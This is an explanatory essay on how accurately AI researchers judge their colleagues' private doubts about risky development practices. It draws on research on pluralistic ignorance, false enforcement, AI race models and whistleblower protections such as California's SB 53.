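# How accurately AI researchers judge their colleagues' private views on safety and risky development

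## Private views, public conduct and guesses about colleagues

People who develop artificial intelligence (AI) have opinions about whether their employer tests its systems enough, releases them too soon or worries too much about its rivals. They also guess at their colleagues' opinions, and they can guess wrong because colleagues do not always say what they think. These mistakes can matter because a person who believes that nobody shares her worry has a reason to keep it to herself. Social psychologists have studied such mistakes for about a century, in groups from college fraternities to prison staff. There is much less evidence about AI researchers, especially those at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable models.

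### A team of one hundred

In a hypothetical team of 100 people at a frontier company, 60 privately think the release schedule is too fast, and 15 of them say so in meetings. When asked how many of the 100 think the schedule is too fast, members guess 25 on average.

A private view is what a person would say about a question if nobody could trace the answer, and on this team 60 per cent privately doubt the schedule. A predicted view is what a person thinks colleagues privately believe, usually given as a percentage who would agree. The prediction gap is the average predicted percentage minus the percentage who actually agree in private, so here it is 25 − 60 = −35 percentage points. The minus sign means that the team underestimates its own doubt. Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* describes the same comparison for a psychology class: average what the members think, average what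 they believe the group thinks, and see whether the two differ significantly. To get both numbers, researchers use a paired question, a survey item that asks for the respondent's own view and then for a guess at the group's answers. (How they persuade people to answer honestly is a separate problem.)

Suppose a newcomer joins the team and attends every meeting. She hears 15 people object, and 85 who either defend the schedule or say nothing about it. She might put the doubters at 15 per cent, or at 25 if she allows for some shyness. But 45 of those 85, more than half, privately share the objection.

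People can easily misjudge what others in their group privately think. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, a review of the research, describes two ways this happens. In a large group nobody can observe everyone, so people judge by the members they see and hear most, who may be unusual. In a small group everyone can observe everyone, but people put on a calm face while taking the calm faces around them as sincere. Miller recounts a 1987 experiment in which confused participants admitted that fear of embarrassment had kept them from asking the experimenter for help, yet assumed that the others had not asked because they were not confused. A silent doubter on the team can make the same mistake if she knows that her own silence is caution but takes the silence of 44 others for agreement.

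### Two errors about a group's opinion

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm or practice but wrongly think most others accept it. The team of 100 fits this definition if most guesses were below half, as the average of 25 suggests.

The social psychologist Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 about an "illusion of universality of opinions". The newer term came from Katz and Allport's *Students' Attitudes* (1931), a book based on a 1926 survey at Syracuse University. In Miller's account, most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, but believed they were outnumbered and consistently voted to keep those students out. Katz and Allport's summary chapter complicates this account. No more than 5 per cent of the students were willing to admit Black students to close social relationships, and Katz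 and Allport suspected that students who blamed group opinion for an exclusion might be rationalising their own attitude. The same doubt applies in offices. An engineer who says he would gladly slow down but his colleagues never would may be misjudging them, excusing a schedule that suits him, or both.

With different numbers, the team could have a prediction gap without pluralistic ignorance in this strict sense. If 40 people doubt the schedule and the average guess is 15, the gap is a large one, −25 points, but the majority does accept the schedule. (Miller uses the term more loosely, for any systematic misjudgement that a group makes about itself.) The gap can also be positive. If 30 people doubt the schedule but they are the most talkative people in the building, the average guess might be 50, a gap of +20. Something like this happened at Vassar College, where a 1972 study found that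 students overestimated how liberal their peers were, and attributed the error to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and faculty. Employees at a company with a vocal safety team could, in principle, overestimate how worried their colleagues are.

The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who do not hold it. The name comes from *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), which reports four studies of Stanford undergraduates. In the best known, an experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated on average that 62 per cent of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent.

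The word "false" misleads a little here, since the effect concerns a difference between two camps and does not depend on either camp being far from the truth. To see it on the team of 100, split the guesses by the guesser's own view. Suppose everyone somehow starts from the true figure of 60 and then moves a quarter of the way towards their own side, meaning towards 100 for a doubter and towards 0 for anyone else. The 60 doubters guess 70 and the other 40 guess 45. That is a false consensus effect of 25 points. The average over the whole team is (60 × 70 + 40 × 45) / 100 = 60, so the prediction gap is zero. Miller makes the general point that errors of this sort cancel across a group. (In this toy version they cancel exactly because everyone leans by the same fraction.)

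If everyone instead starts from the 15 per cent who speak up in meetings, and leans towards their own side as before, doubters guess about 36 per cent and the others about 11. The difference between the camps is still 25 points, but the average guess drops to about 26 per cent, very near the team's original 25. Doubters think doubt is more common than their contented colleagues do because each camp leans towards its own view, and both camps guess far below 60 per cent because they start from a misleading figure.

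False consensus and pluralistic ignorance are therefore compatible. Ross and colleagues noted early on that pluralistic ignorance could mislead both majority and minority without contradicting their claim. In a modest example from their sandwich-board data, the 80 students guessed on average that about 50 per cent would agree to wear the sign, while 60 per cent had agreed. A survey of AI researchers may find that each camp gives a higher estimate of its own size than the other camp does, but that finding doesn't show whether the community as a whole misjudges itself.

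### Saying one thing, and knowing what others know

Preference falsification means responding to social pressure by publicly stating a view one does not hold. The concept comes from the economist Timur Kuran. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, which is choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference. Suppose a manager asks each person in a meeting about a launch date, and 20 of the 45 silent doubters say it looks fine. Those 20 have falsified their preferences, while the 25 who say nothing have concealed their view without stating a false one. A newcomer would have trouble telling either group from people who like the schedule.

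People can falsify their views in public without fooling anyone. Suppose 60 members of the team still have doubts and 15 say so, but the other 45 all assure the manager that the date is fine, and the average guess rises to 60. Everyone has given or heard enough of these assurances to discount them. The prediction gap is now zero, but the public statements misrepresent private views as much as before. People might hide their doubts because they fear losing a promotion or believe a rival would release first anyway. Telling this team that 60 per cent of its members have doubts would give it no new information.

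People can also misjudge their colleagues' views when nobody has said anything false. Members of a team that works remotely and never discusses the schedule, for example, may guess badly because they have so little evidence.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used preference falsification to explain why some revolutions surprised people. Those who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a slight increase in the opposition's apparent size can set off a collapse. Similarly, suppose 15 members of a research team object openly to a project, and each silent doubter would speak after hearing 20 objections. If five more people objected for any reason, the remaining 40 doubters would speak too. This depends on the thresholds, so a team with the same private views but more timid members would stay quiet.

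Members can also be right or wrong about what their colleagues know. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates how this differs from everyone simply knowing the fact, using a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student knows this, but each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, all of them know that the others know.

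Announcing a fact that everyone already knows can change what people do. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. Suppose two are messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Both messy diners already knew that somebody was messy, since each could see the other. Neither moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, realized that the cook meant her, and wiped her face at the first ring. Neither could reason this way before the announcement, because neither could be sure the other knew that anyone was messy.

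Suppose each of the 100 people at the company sees the true figure in a document left open on a shared screen and assumes that nobody else noticed. Everyone would now guess 60, so the prediction gap would be zero. But if asked what their colleagues would guess, they would still say 25. A doubter who would object if she were confident that others expected support may therefore stay silent. If a manager then read the figure out at a meeting of the whole team, it might change a good deal even though everyone had already seen it, because they would all know that their colleagues knew it too. An ordinary paired question would miss this, because it covers only what people think their colleagues believe. The results would look the same as those from the team where everyone discounts the assurances and stays quiet anyway.

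### Which practices, and which doubts

A risky development practice is a choice that trades safety for speed or advantage. A team might cut a four-week test for dangerous capabilities to one week to meet a launch date. A company might start training a stronger model before the safeguards for it are ready. Or it might give customers a model that can act on their computers while its testers still have serious faults to fix, because a competitor has just announced something similar. An honest mistake that saved no time would not count, nor would research that is hazardous however slowly it is done.

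A practice that is risky in this sense may still be a good trade. Some people on the team may know exactly what the shorter test gives up and think the trade is worthwhile, in which case they have no doubts to hide.

Doubting a practice is also different from expecting a catastrophe. An engineer may think that a one-week test is reckless because the model will leak customers' data, yet regard talk of human extinction as science fiction. Her colleague may think that AI has a real chance of killing a great many people and still support the fast schedule, because he believes that the company is more careful than its rivals and ought to stay ahead of them. Suppose that 60 members doubt the schedule, 30 put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent or more, and 20 belong to both groups. Then 40 doubt the schedule but put the chance of catastrophe below 10 per cent, and 10 put it at 10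 per cent or more but don't doubt the schedule. A survey about catastrophe alone would find 30 per cent, and a reader who took that for the share who doubt the schedule would underestimate it by half. For the same reason, researchers' guesses about how their colleagues would answer one question can't be checked against the colleagues' private answers to the other.

### Three explanations of silence

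If a company continues a risky practice and few of its staff object, there are several possible explanations. Many staff may have doubts but misjudge how many of their colleagues share them. Many may have doubts and know that others do too, but keep quiet because competition and penalties outweigh those doubts. Or fewer may have doubts than an outsider would expect, because colleagues disagree and many think the practice is justified.

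Meetings would look much the same in all three cases. A survey of people's own views would help to identify real disagreement, but it could not separate hidden doubt from known doubt, because most people are doubters under both explanations. To separate those two, the survey would also have to ask people to predict their colleagues' views. The table shows each explanation in its pure form, but a real company could be a mixture, with one explanation fitting its researchers and another its sales staff.

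| Explanation | Private views | Predicted views | Reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt is common but hidden | Most people doubt the practice | Much too low: a large negative prediction gap | Doubters think they are nearly alone |
| Doubt is known, but competition and penalties prevail | Most people doubt the practice | About right: a gap near zero | Objecting is costly, or seems useless while rivals carry on |
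| Colleagues really disagree | Opinion is divided, or most people accept the practice | About right on average, though each camp may think itself larger than the other camp thinks it | Many of the silent have no objection |

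## The view that doubt is common but hidden

The argument that hidden doubt keeps a risky development practice going has five steps:

1. Many of the people who carry out the practice privately doubt it.
2. They carry on with the work and mostly keep their doubts to themselves.
3. Each puts her own silence down to caution but takes her colleagues' silence for agreement.
4. So each underestimates how many colleagues share her doubt.
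5. Because she thinks she is nearly alone, she does not object, and the practice continues.

The last step of the argument, that doubters stay quiet because they misjudge their colleagues, needs its own evidence. A doubter may misjudge her colleagues badly, yet she might have kept quiet even if she had known their views, because she wants a promotion. To support the whole argument, researchers have to show both that people underestimate the doubt around them and that they speak less or go along more as a result. Nobody appears to have shown both inside a frontier company, so the evidence comes from other groups.

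### Students, company directors and scientists

The best-known evidence concerns drinking at college. In four studies published in 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students to describe their own attitudes to drinking on campus and estimate those of their peers. Students believed they were more uncomfortable with it than the average student, which cannot be true of a whole student body. They made the same mistake about their own friends, so the error was not just ignorance about strangers. In one study that followed students over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. Some hidden doubt may therefore disappear with time.

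But a gap between two averages doesn't show that most students rejected heavy drinking. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) treat campus drinking as a standard case of pluralistic ignorance, but describe students only as "somewhat uncomfortable about excessive drinking, at least when they are sober".

Other research on drinking is much larger, but it concerns mistakes about behaviour rather than private views. The Daily Princetonian (2005) reported on a study of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities, which found that drinking was in most cases far below what most students thought. A student could know exactly how much her classmates drink and still be wrong about how much they enjoy it.

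According to *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (2002), a review of this research, such mistakes encourage problem drinking and make it worse. But Schroeder and Prentice (1998) cite a finding that students who binge neither too often nor too seldom have more intimate and open friendships. A student who learned that her friends were privately uneasy about drinking might therefore keep drinking with them to stay close.

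Company boards are closer to the AI case, because directors can see that a strategy is going badly and still leave it in place. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors, who do not manage the company and are supposed to judge its strategy independently. Their sample covered more than 200 midsized public corporations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Westphal and Bednar proposed that when a company performs badly, its outside directors underestimate how much the others share their worries about the strategy. Each director is then less likely to voice concern in meetings, and the board is less likely to change course. The survey data supported this theory.

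Of the studies of existing groups, this one bears most directly on the last step of the argument, because it connects the misjudgement to what directors said and what boards did. But Westphal and Bednar did not change what any director believed, so something else could explain the connection. A domineering chief executive, for instance, could both stop directors from learning one another's opinions and stop the board from acting on them. An experiment that told people their colleagues' real views would be a stronger test.

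Malenko's paper on how boards make decisions cites a 1989 survey in which 49 per cent of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand. One of the main reasons was that they did not want to look incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers. A director with that fear has much less reason to stay silent if she knows that most of the board agrees with her, so wrongly assuming that they disagree could keep her from speaking.

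The Stanford Social Innovation Review gives a smaller example. In the mid-1990s Mary Seawell was vice-president of a Denver group that wanted the city to legalise needle exchange for drug users. When the city council refused, an outspoken board member urged the group to go ahead illegally. Seawell and the other seven members were uncomfortable with the idea, but they didn't tell each other during months of meetings about how to do it. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," she recalled. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed. The quarrel that followed with the outspoken member began the organisation's collapse, so the members may also have had some reason to stay silent.

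*Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others* extends the theory from boards to stock-market analysts. Analysts may underestimate how far their peers share their doubts about companies that buy back their own shares, and so keep reacting favourably to buyback plans.

Scientists resemble AI researchers more than directors do, but the main survey of them covers a different question. *Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) analysed answers from 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers had approached 7,760 people in 2002, with adjusted response rates of 43 per cent for early-career scientists and 52 per cent for mid-career scientists. They asked about the ideals that the sociologist Robert Merton attributed to science, such as sharing results openly and putting knowledge before personal gain. The scientists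 reported how far they agreed with these norms, how far they followed them, and how far other scientists did, according to *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, a web page from BITSS, a group that promotes transparent research.

The widest gap was between the scientists' ideals and what they thought other scientists typically did. On average, they saw their colleagues' behaviour as closer to the opposite norms, such as secrecy and self-interest.

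Anderson and her co-authors compared norms with perceived behaviour and did not ask what respondents thought their colleagues believed, so their survey yields no prediction gap and does not show that scientists underestimate each other's ideals. A scientist may think that her colleagues hoard data but feel bad about it. She may also be right about the hoarding. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a meta-analysis in which over 14 per cent of scientists claimed to have witnessed serious misconduct by their peers, and up to 72 per cent questionable research practices. Anderson's survey does suggest that many scientists have a low opinion of how their colleagues behave, and anyone who judges beliefs by behaviour would conclude that those colleagues don't care much about the norms.

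### Reading agreement into silence

Judging beliefs by behaviour is often reasonable. The philosophers Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen argue that people caught in pluralistic ignorance can be rational, since what others do is usually good evidence of what they think. (Other philosophers have questioned this.)

In the hypothetical team of 100 people, 60 doubt the release schedule and 15 of those say so. Suppose a member thinks a certain colleague is as likely to doubt the schedule as not, and then notices that he never objects to it. If she correctly believes that a quarter of doubters speak up, she should lower her estimate only from 50 per cent to 43. The chance of a silent doubter is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, the chance of a silent supporter is 0.5, and 0.375 / 0.875 is about 0.43. If she mistakenly believes that nine in ten doubters speak up, the same calculation gives 9 per cent.

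Her reasoning is sound both times, but in the second case she assumes that other people are much braver than they are. If she keeps her own doubts to herself, that should make her suspicious of the assumption.

Psychologists have good evidence that people go along with groups they privately disagree with. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) describes Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which volunteers had to pick which of three lines was as long as another. On some trials, everyone who answered before them gave the same obviously wrong answer. Volunteers answered wrongly on 32 per cent of those trials, and 74 per cent of volunteers did so at least once, though people who compared the lines alone made almost no mistakes. Observers tend to overlook such pressure. Willer and colleagues point to "correspondence bias", the tendency to assume that people's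 private beliefs match their public behaviour.

Members could misjudge the team even if everyone spoke honestly. Suppose two of the ten senior members and 58 of the 90 juniors doubt the schedule, so 60 per cent of the team has doubts. If half of the remarks members hear about the schedule come from the senior members, only about 42 per cent of those remarks will express doubt (half of 20 per cent plus half of 64 per cent). If juniors were reluctant to contradict senior colleagues, the figure would be even lower.

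Friends can help people correct such impressions. Centola and colleagues describe research from 2003 on five vegetarian housing cooperatives for students. Residents overestimated support for dietary rules that people enforced in public and broke in private. They judged the norms more accurately in cooperatives that encouraged close contact, because people were more likely to admit a lapse to a friend.

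Westphal and Bednar found something similar on boards, where directors were most likely to misjudge one another when they differed in gender, education and work background and had few friendships among them. The psychologist Benoît Monin told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this result was thought-provoking because people usually blame a board's silence on its members being too close. He and the researchers agreed that social ties could either encourage doubters to speak or keep them quiet, and that nobody yet knew when each happens. A close-knit research team might judge its own members' doubts accurately but misjudge those of other teams.

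### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

Some doubters may go beyond keeping quiet or going along and criticise colleagues who object. An engineer who privately thinks the launch is too early might call a colleague alarmist for saying so, because she worries that others will otherwise notice that her own enthusiasm is fake. Centola and colleagues call this false enforcement, and it could make a norm much harder to change. If people are wrong to expect punishment for objecting, they will find out when the first objector comes to no harm, but if doubters punish him, everyone learns that objecting is risky.

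Centola and colleagues built a computer simulation to test whether a few enthusiasts could set this off in a reluctant population. It has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. In the basic version, five agents are true believers in a norm and the other 995 privately reject it. The believers have a conviction, S, of 1, so no amount of pressure moves them, while the sceptics' convictions range evenly from just above 0 to 0.38. At the start, every agent acts on its private view and nobody enforces anything.

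An agent then looks at its neighbours and works out the net pressure, P, which is the number who enforce the norm minus the number who enforce its opposite, divided by the number of neighbours. It follows these rules:

- A sceptic complies with the norm if P > S.
- A sceptic who complies also enforces the norm if P > S + K, where K = 0.125 is the cost of enforcing.
- An agent that is acting on its private view enforces that view if S × W > K, where W is the share of its neighbours who are acting against it.

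Suppose three of the believers sit side by side. Each has at least six neighbours who ignore the norm, so S × W is at least 1 × 6/8 = 0.75, well above 0.125, and all three start to enforce. Two of the nearby sceptics have all three believers as neighbours, so P for each is 3/8, or 0.375. Nearly any sceptic would comply under that much pressure, and the two-thirds or so with S below 0.25 would also enforce.

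If these two sceptics do enforce, four more will have three enforcing neighbours and none pushing the other way, so they will probably enforce too, and the pressure will spread outwards. The believers stop enforcing once all their neighbours comply, because their W then falls to zero. The sceptics continue because they are now responding to each other.

The result depends heavily on who can see whom. If every agent can see all the others, five enforcers produce a pressure of about 5/999, or 0.005, but even the most timid sceptic needs more than 0.125 to start enforcing. No cascade starts unless believers make up about a third of the population. On the grid, five believers usually fail to start a cascade if they are scattered at random, but nearly always succeed if they are clustered, even when Centola and colleagues add five equally stubborn sceptics. Long-distance connections help prevent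 cascades because they give agents a more representative sample of the population. When the researchers replace more than about a tenth of the local ties with random ones, the cascades stop altogether.

In one extension of the model, sceptics who have enforced the norm for long enough start to believe in it, much as the men in the drinking study moved towards the supposed norm. Surprisingly, this destroys the norm, because converts have nothing to hide and so stop pressing others. The firmer sceptics around them then feel free to disobey. In the run that Centola and colleagues present, two-thirds of the population eventually refuse to comply.

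The simulation shows that a handful of enthusiasts could start such a cascade under these rules, but Centola and colleagues do not claim that real groups follow them. The agents respond to actual enforcement, and none of the rules involves what they think their neighbours privately believe. A group like this could therefore fit the second explanation, in which people know about each other's doubts but conform because of penalties. Their doubt is hidden only if false enforcement also misleads people about what the enforcers think.

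Willer and colleagues ran three experiments to test this and the claim that doubters enforce at all. In the first, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B came from the same bottle, and C contained vinegar. Before grading the wines, each student saw grades from four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer program. These tasters praised A and on average rated B below C. A fifth simulated taster then gave B the same grade as A. Of the 51 students whose data were available, 27 rated B below A.

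Half the students then graded the other tasters' skill in public, and half did so in private. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the majority above the dissenter in public, but those grading in private rated the dissenter higher. Students who had not gone along rated the dissenter higher in both settings.

Some of the 27 may have sincerely preferred wine A. The wines were identical, yet 11 students went against the majority and rated B above A, so others could just as easily have imagined that A was better. But sincere tasters should have graded the dissenter about the same whether or not anyone was watching.

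The second experiment replaced the wine with a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The 76 students thought it was by a distinguished Harvard philosopher. Those who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, between a D (1) and a C (2). Those who graded it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73, or nearly a B. In public, students who had praised the text again rated their fellow admirers above a lone critic. In private, they rated the admirers and the critic about equally, so this time they showed no secret preference for the critic.

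In the third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the same passage in a group discussion, and guessed what that person had written about it in an earlier confidential questionnaire. Students who learned that the person had rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3 guessed, on average, a private opinion of 7.73 out of 10. Those who learned that the person had rated both at 5 guessed 6.31. Criticising a dissenter therefore made the praise look more sincere. The simulation does not include this link between criticising dissenters and mistaken beliefs.

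The same experiment suggests that people are wary of taking agreement at face value, although the third step of the argument might seem to require that they do so. Students reported that suspicion of pretence weighed heavily in their guesses when the person had praised the text without marking down the critic (5.36 on a seven-point scale), but less when the person had marked the critic down (3.65). A newcomer to an AI team might therefore doubt colleagues who merely agree with the schedule, but believe a colleague who rebukes someone for questioning it.

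The participants were students who didn't know each other, and they risked nothing by giving a dissenter a bad grade. Willer and colleagues think false enforcement could be stronger in groups whose members depend on each other's approval, and rarer where criticizing others is risky.

### Researchers who argue in public

One objection is that AI researchers, unlike students at a party or directors on a polite board, argue about risk openly in papers, talks and public letters, so a researcher with doubts can easily find out that others share them. The simulation gives this objection some support, because no small group of believers can start a cascade in it when everyone sees everyone else.

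A pilot for the wine experiment also supports it. The simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, but the 18 participants ignored them and rated the untainted wine higher. Willer and colleagues suggest that people may need to feel some uncertainty before mild social pressure can make them conform. A researcher who is sure that a practice is reckless may be just as hard to sway.

The best reply is that people can debate AI risk in general without revealing what they think of a particular practice. An engineer may have read dozens of public statements about human extinction and still not know whether the person at the next desk thinks next month's launch is too early. She may also be unsure herself whether one week of testing is enough, which would make her more like the students comparing two identical wines than the ones who could taste vinegar. Public debate also exposes thousands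 of researchers to the same few prominent people, whose views may be unusual, rather than to the views of their colleagues in general.

Academics can misjudge their colleagues even about things they do in the open. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* reports researchers' guesses about what percentage of their discipline posts data or code online. Respondents in every discipline underestimated it, although anyone can see such postings. Part of the error may come from the wording, since the survey compared guesses about how many researchers "engage in" posting with the share of respondents who had ever done it. The error also concerns behaviour rather than private views. Still, it makes it harder to assume that researchers in an open community must judge one another accurately.

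Openness may also come too late to help. In the simulation, a small group can't start a cascade when all agents can see each other. But once everyone is enforcing the norm, no agent has a reason to stop, even with full visibility and no true believers left. If a company began to encourage open discussion after years of mocking worriers, its staff might go on mocking them.

None of this shows that AI researchers underestimate their colleagues' doubts. They could even overestimate those doubts, as the Vassar students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The direct way to find out is to ask researchers to predict one another's answers, as surveys did with specialists in language processing in 2022 and with people who work on AI alignment in 2024.

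## The view that concern is known but competition and penalties prevail

Suppose two engineers from the team of 100 admit to each other over lunch that the release schedule worries them. Neither is surprised, and both go back to work on the release. One thinks a rival would take the company's customers if the launch slipped by a month, and the other remembers that the last person who complained was penalized.

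On this view, employees judge their colleagues' concerns well enough, but competition and penalties keep a risky development practice going. Executives expect to lose so much by slowing down alone that they would continue even if most employees objected. Employees who object are penalized whether or not the company changes course. Either pressure can exist without the other, since a company with no rivals could still fire its critics, and one that welcomed criticism could still race its competitors.

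### Two games between two companies

Suppose two frontier companies each decide whether to race or to slow down and test properly. The table gives one company's payoffs in arbitrary units. These payoffs reflect everything its executives care about, including safety. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| This company | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 5 in the first game, 3 in the second | 2 |

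In the first game, a company scores higher by racing whether its rival slows (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An executive who discovered that her counterpart at the other company was tired of racing would still do better by racing.

The second game changes only the payoff for racing alone, which might be just 3 if, for example, customers distrust a company that rushes while its rival takes care. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing pays 4p on average and racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. An executive who puts p at 50 per cent should race (racing pays 2.5 and slowing pays 2), and one who puts it at 80 per cent should slow (slowing pays 3.2 and racing pays 2.8).

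So correcting executives' beliefs about each other can change what the companies do only in the second game, and only if it moves an estimate across the threshold. Raising an estimate from 30 to 60 per cent would change nothing, while lowering an overoptimistic one from 75 to 55 per cent would start a race. Even if each executive learns that the other would prefer to slow, both will race if each still expects the other to race, and both expectations will turn out to be right. Each has to be fairly confident that the other is confident too, so common knowledge matters here as it did at the picnic.

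The payoffs can change. If a company that raced alone lost enough engineers to its more careful rival to reduce its payoff by 2 units, the 5 in the first game would fall to 3, and the companies would be playing the second game.

Executives decide whether to race or slow down, so the relevant beliefs are the ones they hold about the rival company's executives. A survey that asks staff about their colleagues doesn't measure those beliefs. Engineers at one company might learn that 60 per cent of the rival's engineers also want to slow down and still not know what the rival's chief executive will do. Staff affect the outcome only if they change what their executives want or what they stand to lose by racing, for instance by resigning.

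WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging a slower pace, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Executives in either game have a reason to call for everyone to slow down together, because both companies prefer 4 to 2 in the first game as well as the second. Their statements therefore don't show which game they are playing. That depends on what each of them would do if he were sure that the others had already slowed.

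### A race in which nobody is mistaken

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016, models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no caution) and 1 (total caution). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

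A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because it might have won anyway and would now be more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

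With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams and the same values, the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity between the two teams falls to one-half, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

This model shows the effect of competition alone, since every team correctly anticipates how careful its rivals will be, and the odds of a safe outcome can still be only even. Mistaken beliefs could make the outcome worse. In the two-team example, a team that wrongly expected its rival to take no precautions would do best with a safety level of one-third, while a team that expected its rival to take every precaution would choose about 0.82. Expecting more care from a rival can therefore make a team more careful in this model, but in this example even complete trust would not make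 it fully careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each knows its own capability, because weaker teams cut safety to catch up. It is also 67 per cent if each team knows the other's capability as well, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This result concerns knowledge of technical capability, so it is not a reason to hide how worried people are.

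The model treats each team as a single decision-maker, with no staff who might object or leave. It also has no regulator, and the teams cannot make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams as ways to lower the danger. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the model can show how competition might override well-informed doubt but not how often it does.

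### What objecting can cost

The best-documented penalty at a frontier company comes from 2024. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, as The Information reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. (Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, a non-profit that supports insiders who report risks and campaigns for stronger protection.)

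After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the clauses and released most former employees from them. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, according to AIWI, and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover reports of illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. The following month, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported on a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements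 could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such disclosures.

These terms show that objecting could be very expensive, but not that staff judged their colleagues correctly. They may even have helped to hide doubt. People who leave a company because they object to its conduct are well placed to tell those who remain that the doubts exist, and an agreement that silences them keeps that information from everyone else.

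A suspected penalty can deter staff from speaking up even when nobody can prove it was one. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. Most of her former colleagues cannot tell which account is true, and a cautious one might keep quiet in case hers is.

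### Legal protection and distrust of internal channels

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which addresses some of these problems. The law covers frontier developers, defined by the computing power they use to train a model. According to the text on FindLaw, they may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. If a dismissed employee shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

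*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, describes several limits on this protection. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. It does not cover contractors. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

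The catastrophic-risk rule would probably not cover an engineer who thinks a one-week test is reckless because the model will leak customers' data. She would have a stronger claim to protection if her employer had promised a four-week test in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Breaking that promise could violate the law, and California protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities.

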